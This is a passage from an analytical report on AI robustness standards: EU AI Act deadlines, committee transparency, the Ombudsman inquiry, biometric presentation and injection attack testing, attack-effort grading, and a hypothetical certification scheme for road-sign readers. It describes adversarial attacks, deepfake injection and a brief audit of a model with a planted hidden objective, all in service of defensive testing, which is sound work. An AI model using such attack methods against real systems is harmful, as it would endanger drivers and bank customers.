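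Providers of the systems listed in Annex III now have until December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before, and providers of AI in regulated products have until August 2028, twelve months longer. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only when standards and other support were available. The regulation sets fixed dates instead, so the duties can begin before the standards exist. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels has only given itself more time.

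### What more time would cure

The committee needs time to solve some of the problems. In November 2025, Commission representatives told its members that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for that meeting, so the committee presumably lacked particular skills rather than members.

The Commission has also sent work back. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later listed the main problems they found, including the level of detail in the technical requirements and how the standards fitted together. A later review of the cybersecurity draft led to a complete rewrite. The Commission also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a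 different sense from the Act. The committee therefore had to write its own quality management standard.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is a reason to doubt that more experts and another year or two would produce a test of resistance to attack, although they could fix all the problems above. The Commission's deadlines did not bind ISO, because the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC. Part 2 of the series appeared in 2023, and the December 2025 draft of part 3 still has only two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness.

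### Who writes the drafts

European standards depend on consensus. A committee negotiates a text, national standards bodies put it out for public comment, and those bodies then normally vote on it. A sentence that permits several methods is easier to agree on than one that names a single attack and a limit, because nobody has to give up their preferred method.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted the committee's 143 members and found that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 percent, while 9 percent represented civil society groups (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The Commission instead cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts.

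Both figures may be right. The questionnaire presumably covers only those who answered it, and a consultant might count as independent. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission says it has no official statistics.

Companies that will have to pass a test have an interest in setting its limit themselves, and the ISO draft lets them do so, but that doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The Commission argues that the work requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Expertise is already short, so excluding those people would probably delay the standards further.

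Standards organisations' habits may contribute to the delay as much as the interests involved. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that these organisations tend to focus more on processes than on specific outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A committee with this habit will readily require providers to plan and document their attack tests without specifying which attacks to test.

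Before the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, it checks the text against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and can object if it falls short. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. Tests must be reproducible. A clause as loose as the ISO draft's two sentences on attacks would fail this check if the Commission applied it strictly.

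The Commission can reject a harmonised standard or ask for changes, but it cannot write the technical content itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to issue its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 it said it wasn't planning any at that stage, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

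In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. In an earlier reply to the group, the European Commission (2025) pointed out that organisations concerned with fundamental rights take part in this work much more than in standards for other products.

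In the same answer, the Commission denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with EU case law in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter with which she opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In 2024 it added that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

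In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. But the Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, so the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished texts.

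CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents internal, but that anyone may comment during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which they said went beyond their usual practice. Anjinho was not fully satisfied. She noted in her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to documents from the drafting process.

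The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which is summarised in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve more of civil society, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later she publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

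Her inquiry concerned democratic accountability, but secrecy also makes the tests harder to improve. Tests of image classifiers improved because researchers published the code for their defences and others broke them. Someone who could show in an afternoon that a draft attack test is too weak can't see the draft until the enquiry. Under the emergency measures, their comment may then come too late for the first edition. Copyright still limits access after publication. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers often work with other definitions of robustness because the standards aren't publicly available.

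A decision to publish drafts could remove this obstacle quickly, but the passage of time won't.

### Can one standard serve every sector?

A more basic reason for the missing tests may be that a standard for all sectors can't name the right tests or limits. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the use case, the data and the model determine which tests make sense. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of general standards that would still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

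They support their argument by comparing two published studies of medical image classifiers. In the first, researchers tested a network for detecting kidney cancer in images of stained tissue against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested whether it also worked on American X-rays. Both studies used the same general type of network, but their robustness tests had almost nothing in common.

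The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The two teams asked different questions, but each could also have asked the other's, since someone could tamper with a chest X-ray and a tissue classifier may be given slides from a new hospital. Both teams used the same measure of how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, before and after the change. The attacks in the kidney study included PGD and AutoAttack, which researchers had developed on everyday photographs. So the measure and the attacks carried over between fields, leaving the use case to determine which changes to test and how much loss of performance to accept.

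Other fields divide the work this way. The standard IEC 61000-4-3 sets out how to test whether electronic equipment keeps working when exposed to radio waves. Separate standards fix the strength of the waves, which over the main frequency range is 3 volts per metre for equipment in homes and offices and 10 for industrial equipment. The manufacturer still specifies the minimum performance during exposure. An AI provider would do much the same under the ISO draft, but unlike the manufacturer, it could also make the test easier by choosing a weaker attack.

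Antibiotic testing, where the threat also changes, shows that laboratories can share a procedure while judging results against hundreds of different limits. They use a common reference method, ISO 20776-1, to measure how much of an antibiotic stops a bacterium from growing. The limit for calling a strain resistant depends on the drug and the species, and the European committee EUCAST publishes updated tables of these limits every year. The comparison with AI is imperfect because bacteria adapt to the drug, whereas AI developers can adapt to the test.

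The layered framework that Tamponi and colleagues propose is similar, with standards for particular domains below the general ones. It would also include a repository of recommended methods that the standards bodies would keep up to date. The European committee has already begun to divide its work by type of task, with separate projects on evaluating computer vision and language processing, but these cover the quality of a system's results, not attacks.

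More time would let the committee write a common procedure, but time alone would not settle the limits. Someone has to decide how many missed tumours or wrongly refused loans are acceptable, and experts in machine learning have no special authority to make that decision.

### What an outside tester can see

A written procedure is useless to a laboratory that can't get at the product. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished access to a system's outputs, to its inner workings, and to information about its development and use. Applied to the tests in the preceding sections, their distinction gives the following:

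| Access | What the tester can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Try black-box attacks, plant hints, compare decisions for different groups | Weaknesses that only a gradient search or internal analysis would find |
| Parameters | Run gradient attacks, attempt proofs, switch neurons off, train a copy further to bring out hidden behaviour | How the maker chose the data, and which tests the product failed earlier |
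| Documents, data and internal test results | Check whether test cases were in the training data, aim attacks at known weaknesses | How the product behaves, unless the tester can also run it |

Query access is often enough to fail a system, because a successful attack counts however the tester found it. Further access matters most when the attacks fail, because a tester who had the parameters and still found nothing has searched much more thoroughly than one who had only the customer's interface. In the 2025 exercise with a planted objective, the only team that failed was also the only one limited to sending prompts.

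Makers have legitimate reasons to refuse testers access to a model's parameters, which may be their most valuable asset. Anyone who copies the parameters has the product. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards. For instance, a tester could run an attack on the maker's own computers and take away only the results. This protects the parameters, but the maker has to build the facility, and most makers will do so only if a law or a large customer requires it.

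Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state) can obtain a system's parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and has given reasons for its request. This order is wrong for an attack test, which should begin with a gradient search that needs the parameters. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so they have full access but are not independent.

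Self-assessment also helps to explain the shortage of accredited laboratories, meaning those whose competence in particular tests an official body has confirmed. If providers don't have to hire a laboratory, few laboratories will recruit people who can break defences. A laboratory can seek accreditation for its own method if it validates it, but another laboratory using a different method might reach the opposite verdict. A common method would solve this, but the committee would need several competent laboratories to check whether it gives consistent results. Someone will have to pay for the first comparison between laboratories before there is a market for the tests.

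### Duties that arrive before the tests

Lawmakers have acted before the methods are ready. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cybersecurity and loss of human control. By October, the Commission had not even requested a harmonised standard for these models. It refers providers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

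From 2028, the US state of Illinois will require large developers of the most capable models to undergo independent audits every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors can examine a developer's records without a common test method, but they cannot reliably compare two developers' jailbreak results if the developers measured jailbreaks in different ways.

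Such laws may speed up work on the methods by creating paying customers for tests. They may also lead companies and auditors to settle for whatever they can finish by the deadline, and a review of documents is the easiest to finish.

### The case for waiting

Some delay could be an advantage. A standard takes years to write and revise, while attacks improve within months. If a committee had adopted a fixed set of attacks in 2018, laboratories might still be certifying defences that researchers broke long ago. Tamponi and colleagues warn that static standards can steer providers towards obsolete methods, and that benchmarks may go out of date within months. Developers can also train specifically for a published test, and may spend money on passing it that would otherwise have gone into better defences.

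An invented example shows how much less useful a test could become once developers train their products to pass it. Suppose that 50 of 100 products resist attack and always pass, and that the test at first detects 30 of the 50 vulnerable ones. Of the 70 products that pass, 20 are vulnerable, or 29 percent. After developers train for the test, it detects only 10 vulnerable products, so 40 of the 90 that pass are vulnerable, or 44 percent. Without any test, 50 percent of the products a buyer could choose from would be vulnerable. Even the weakened test therefore helps a buyer who understands what it can miss, but a buyer who takes a pass as proof of security might be better off without it.

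Providers will have to publish their test results with or without a common method, so waiting for a good one won't keep weak tests out of use. A mediocre common test would at least make the results comparable, and researchers could show publicly where it falls short.

The case for waiting is stronger for tests of explanations than for tests of adversarial vulnerability. An outdated attack on a classifier passes too many products, but any product it breaks is vulnerable, so its failing verdicts remain correct. A flawed test of explanations can also fail a correct explanation. For example, a test that removes features and retrains the model may do this when features are redundant. A committee that made such a test compulsory would push makers towards explanations that score well but describe their models less accurately. It is therefore better to wait until researchers have checked these tests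 on more models whose workings are known.

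## Security tests that already work, and a scheme built on them

Laboratories already use a standard method to attack one kind of learned system, biometric recognition. Phones and banking apps use trained models to recognise faces and fingerprints, and impostors try to fool them with printed photographs, videos and masks. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) sets out how to test defences against such fakes and how to report the results.

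The laboratory first sorts the fakes into types. Fakes of one type are made in the same way and differ only in the person they imitate, so photographs printed on paper are one type and silicone masks another. The laboratory then presents each type many times and counts how often the system accepts it. Busch (2024), in *ISO/IEC 30107*, gives the standard's definition of the error rate, which is calculated separately for each type. The rate for the most successful type matters most.

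Suppose a laboratory presents ten types of fake 150 times each. Nine types never succeed, and one succeeds 30 times:

$$\text{average} = \frac{30}{1{,}500} = 2\%, \qquad \text{worst type} = \frac{30}{150} = 20\%$$

An impostor who knows which type works will use only that one, so 20 percent is the better guide to the risk. The average is also easy to manipulate. Adding ten more types that never succeed would halve it to 1 percent, but the rate for the worst type would still be 20 percent.

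### From a method to a verdict

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so certification programmes set their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords, has the best documented programme, set out in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes the tests run by iBeta, a commercial laboratory.

| Test | Types of fake | Presentations per type | Highest permitted success rate |
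|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO, login component, lower levels | 14 | 150 | 15% for each type (22 of 150) |
| FIDO, login component, higher levels | 14 | 150 | 7% for each type (10 of 150) |
| FIDO, remote face check | 14 | 150 | 7% for each type and 4% overall (84 of 2,100) |
| iBeta Level 2, fake detection only | 5 | 150 on average | 1% |

The system with the 20 percent weakness would fail all of these tests. A system that accepted ten fakes of every type would meet each separate limit for remote face checks but fail the overall one, because its 140 errors would exceed the 84 allowed.

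In a FIDO test, the laboratory first enrols 15 people as the system's genuine users. It then makes one fake of each of 14 types for each person, 210 in all, and presents each fake ten times. Six of the types must be simple enough for a layman to make in a day, such as a photograph shown on a phone. The other eight take a proficient attacker up to a week, and the laboratory has to tailor four of these to the product's own technology. The test therefore combines a fixed list with some adaptive attacks. FIDO's staff approve the selection and check that different laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes.

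Several rules prevent misleading passes. The laboratory has to check that its fakes are good enough, for example by showing that they fool a similar system without fake detection. Checks for a stalled attack on an image classifier serve the same purpose. The maker can't change the system's settings between the test with fakes and the test with genuine users, so a system can't pass by rejecting everyone. The laboratory also logs every attempt and reports how much experience its testers have.

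The pass mark is stricter than it looks, because a product has to stay within the 7 percent limit for all 14 types. If every type had a true success rate of 5 percent and all trials were independent, the product would pass only about 14 percent of the time. At a true rate of 2 percent, it would almost always pass. The FIDO Alliance acknowledges this variation and expects makers to aim well below the limit.

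### Attackers who bypass the camera

An impostor can bypass the camera with software that imitates a webcam and feeds a deepfake video directly into a banking app. The ISO/IEC 30107 series doesn't cover such injection attacks, because they happen after image capture. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* explains that they are also easier to repeat on a large scale than physical fakes. Under FIDO's programme, the maker documents its protections against these attacks, and the laboratory checks only the documentation.

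Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was already examining injection attacks in 2021. CEN's European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), was approved for provisional application, initially for three years. ISO and IEC used it as the starting point for their own standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which they plan to publish in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). On that schedule, an international test for a new kind of attack will have taken about six years, even in a field with experienced laboratories and paying customers.

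The first working draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), measures something different from the test for physical fakes. It doesn't require an error rate for attacks. If an attack gets through once and the laboratory can reproduce it, the product has a vulnerability. The draft instead specifies the minimum effort:

| Level of evaluation | Kinds of fake data | Ways of injecting them | Person-days |
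|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | at least 10 | at least 2 | 25 |
| High | at least 15 | at least 3 | at least 30 |

The laboratory also has to try attacks that are not listed in the product's threat description. This prevents the maker from defining the test so narrowly that the product is bound to pass.

### Grading attacks by effort

With enough time and money, someone can defeat almost any product, so a rule that no attack may ever succeed would fail nearly everything. Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards, solves this problem by grading each successful attack by its difficulty. A presentation by NIST lists the five factors. The gradations below come from a European biometrics project that FIDO Alliance cites:

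| Factor | From easy to difficult |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day, a week or a month, or longer |
| Expertise | layman, proficient, expert, several experts |
| Knowledge of the product | public, restricted, sensitive, critical |
| Access to the product | easy, moderate, difficult |
| Equipment | standard, specialised, bespoke |

Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up. Under the injection draft, they score the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. An attack that totals 10 to 19 points is rated basic, 20 to 29 enhanced basic, 30 to 39 moderate, and 40 or more high. A product evaluated at the substantial level has to withstand attacks rated up to moderate.

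In a hypothetical example, a laboratory finds two ways to defeat a face check. One uses free deepfake software and scores 14 points for discovery and 8 for repetition, for a total of 22. The other needs a specially built device and confidential design documents, and scores 43. At the substantial level, only the 22-point attack counts against the product.

This procedure is a practical answer to the objection that nobody can standardise adaptive attacks. It fixes how long evaluators try, what they have access to and how they grade the attacks they find, and leaves the choice of attack to them. Two laboratories may still find different attacks, but they can agree on how a given attack affects the verdict.

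However, the draft notes that an attack's level can change over time. Once someone publishes a tool, an attack that used to take an expert a month may take a layman an afternoon. AI agents that write attack code will probably speed this up, so evaluators should grade attacks using the tools available on the day of the test.

### Why biometrics is the easier case

A face check only has to decide whether the person at the camera is the enrolled person. The laboratory knows the right answer because it made the fake, so nobody has to judge whether an output was harmful, as they would with a chatbot. Physical fakes also take time and materials to make, so an attacker can't try thousands of slightly different masks the way they could try thousands of pixel patterns with a gradient search.

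A less obvious advantage is that the system can safely refuse. FIDO doesn't count failing to read a fake at all as an error, because the impostor still hasn't got in. For a road-sign reader, however, failing to see an altered stop sign is a dangerous mistake.

The advantages shrink as attacks become digital. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, a specialist in biometric testing calls the detection of physical fakes "fairly mature", while injection is what the industry fears most in 2026. The injection draft relies on person-days and expert grading, which is therefore probably a better model for AI products in general than FIDO's fixed number of presentations.

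### What a robustness audit should cover

Owotogbe and colleagues have compiled the most complete list of requirements for a robustness audit, drawing 43 from 74 studies and asking 128 practitioners to rate them. The requirements include stating the claim being audited, checking the quality of the test data, using independent auditors, giving them access to the system and reassessing it after changes. Comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, on components from other companies. An auditor should identify these components, assess how their failure or alteration could affect the system, and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion.

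Respondents agreed with the requirements in 81 percent of their ratings, and no requirement got less than 72 percent agreement. This is weak evidence that the requirements would improve an audit. Most respondents (57 percent) were aged 18 to 24, and only about a third had taken part in an audit or assessment of robustness. It is also easy to agree that an audit should document its findings. The researchers point out that nobody has yet tried the full list in real audits.

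The list is still useful for checking whether a scheme has left something out. Owotogbe and colleagues' advice to standards bodies is more debatable. They recommend common rules for supporting a claim and advise against prescribing a single test, metric or threshold. That makes sense for a standard covering every AI system, but FIDO's programme shows that, for a single kind of product, a fixed minimum and a common limit can work alongside tests tailored to the product.

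### A scheme for a road-sign reader

The same approach could work for an in-car camera system that reads road signs. The scheme below combines the biometric tests with the methods from earlier sections. All figures for the product and the limits are invented. "Partly ready" means laboratories could carry out the step now but would not yet reach consistent verdicts.

| Step | Status | What is missing |
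|---|---|---|
| Written claim | Ready | Nothing technical, but someone has to choose the limits |
| Fixed minimum battery | Partly ready | An agreed list of altered signs |
| Adaptive attack with a set budget | Partly ready | A points scale for sign readers |
| Mathematical proof | Unproven for this product | Verifiers that can handle sign classifiers |
| Explanation checks | Partly ready as a minimum | Evidence that passing them means an explanation is faithful |
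| User test | Partly ready | Agreed cases and a minimum benefit |
| Report with uncertainty | Partly ready | Measured differences between laboratories |
| Expiry and retesting | Partly ready | Data on how quickly results become outdated |

**The claim.** The maker and the laboratory begin with a statement that the tests can refute:

> Version 2.3, on the named camera and processor, reads at least 98 percent of unaltered signs correctly. It misreads or misses each of twelve listed types of altered sign in at most 5 percent of passes. No attack that scores below 40 points makes it miss a stop sign or read a speed limit as a higher one.

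The first sentence prevents the maker from improving security by making ordinary performance worse. A vehicle safety authority, not the maker, should set the figures of 5 percent and 40 points.

In the fixed battery of tests, the laboratory drives past real signs that it has altered with stickers, paint, dirt or printed overlays, and reports the type of alteration that the system handles worst. It also runs AutoAttack on secret photographs. A camera system can't fail on that result alone, but the result can suggest patterns worth printing as overlays.

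FIDO's 150 presentations come from 15 fakes used ten times each, which is a poor design for this purpose. If results for the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, driving past 15 signs ten times each gives only as much information as about 27 independent passes, and even a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 11 percent. Driving past 75 signs twice each gives as much information as about 100 independent passes, and a perfect score would rule out rates above about 3 percent. Making more signs costs more than reusing the same ones, but a proper test of a 5 percent limit with only 150 passes requires it.

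For the adaptive attack, a team then gets 30 person-days, a stated amount of computing time, the model's parameters and the strongest available AI agent. It can use gradient searches to design stickers, but an attack counts only if it works on a physical sign and the team can repeat it. The evaluators grade each successful attack, and any grade below 40 points refutes the claim.

To estimate what one team misses, a second team could work separately with the same budget. Suppose one team finds six attacks, the other finds five, and three are the same. If all attacks were equally easy to find, the likely total would be

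$$\frac{6 \times 5}{3} = 10$$

The teams have found eight different attacks, so by this estimate about two remain undiscovered. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Having a second team test every product before certification would be expensive, but a scheme could do it for a sample of products to learn how reliable its laboratories are.

**Proof.** In this year's verification competition, no tool proved any case for the road-sign classifiers, so the laboratory would probably have no proofs to report for the main network. It should still attempt proofs for any small network that decides how the car responds to a sign reading. Such a network may have only a few inputs, like the networks used for aircraft collision avoidance.

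**Explanation checks.** Suppose the maker supplies heatmaps to help engineers investigate misreadings. The laboratory trains a copy of the model on photographs in which a small yellow square determines the label, and confirms that changing the square changes the answer. The heatmaps must then highlight the square. As a control, the laboratory trains a second copy on photographs in which the squares appear at random, and this copy's heatmaps should mostly leave them unhighlighted. The laboratory also replaces the product's weights with random numbers to check that the heatmaps change.

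To show that a heatmap is accurate for the real product, the maker has to state a narrower claim. For instance, it could claim that covering the highlighted area changes the reading in at least 80 percent of cases, while covering another part of the sign of the same size and shape changes it in at most 20 percent. If the heatmap fails, the maker should lose the right to advertise it as an explanation, but needn't be barred from selling a secure sign reader.

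In the user test, engineers try to identify the causes of 16 misreadings. The laboratory knows these causes, such as a dirty lens, a sticker or a wrong label in the training data. Half of the engineers also see heatmaps. The test can be small if the standard requires a large benefit, and a benefit too small for such a test to detect may not be worth certifying. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent in correctly identified causes, at the usual significance level and power, takes about 90 independent judgements per group, or about ten engineers in each after allowing for differences in skill.

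The laboratory reports the count and margin of error for every type of altered sign, the grade of every successful attack, and the unsuccessful attempts. It also lists what the test left out. For example, a certificate based on altered signs doesn't cover an attacker who breaks into the car's data network and replaces the camera's pictures, just as a test with masks doesn't cover injection. The laboratory can't state how much another laboratory's result might differ until several laboratories have tested the same reader.

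The certificate lapses after a year, a period that is a guess until there are data on how quickly attacks improve. New weights would require repeating the fixed battery, and a new camera would require repeating all the physical tests. A newly published attack should also trigger a review. Suppose the team found a laser attack that scored 26 points for discovery and 17 for repetition. With a total of 43, the attack didn't count against the product. If someone then publishes instructions that reduce discovery to 3 points, the total falls to 20, and the product no longer meets its claim even though it hasn't changed.

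### The alternative: a reviewed safety argument

A regulator could ask the maker for a safety case instead of relying on a common test. A safety case is an argument that breaks a claim such as "the car responds safely to road signs" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Independent experts then look for gaps. Operators of railways and offshore oil platforms have long used safety cases, and the US standard UL 4600 applies the idea to autonomous vehicles.

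A safety case can cover matters that no test of the sign reader includes. The maker can argue, for example, that a misread speed limit does little harm because the car compares it with a digital map. The maker can also include evidence for which no standard method exists yet. A safety case therefore suits new kinds of systems, and it may be the only realistic option for general-purpose chatbots at present.

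The weakness of a safety case is that the maker writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and two reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same document. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Experts had been involved at every stage of its safety case, but the official review found that it was riddled with errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

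The two approaches work best together. A safety case for the car could use the sign reader's certificate as evidence for one of its smaller claims. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the rest of the car copes when the reader fails, without having to decide whether the maker's own attack was strong enough.

### What aviation and medicine add

Aviation's strict software rules don't transfer easily to learned systems. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers have to trace the code to written requirements. For the most critical software, they also have to show that their tests exercise every decision in the code and every condition that affects it. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions, so a handful of photographs might exercise all of it while showing almost nothing about what the network has learned. Aviation's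 practice of scaling the required evidence to the consequences of failure does transfer. A sign reader that only displays signs to the driver could have a smaller attack budget than one that controls the brakes.

The scheme could handle updates the way US medical regulation does. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can have the Food and Drug Administration approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes each change, how the maker will test it and what result it must achieve. The maker of the sign reader could use such a plan to retrain its model every month, running only the fixed battery each time. The plan would also need a rule for attacks that nobody had foreseen when the regulator approved it.
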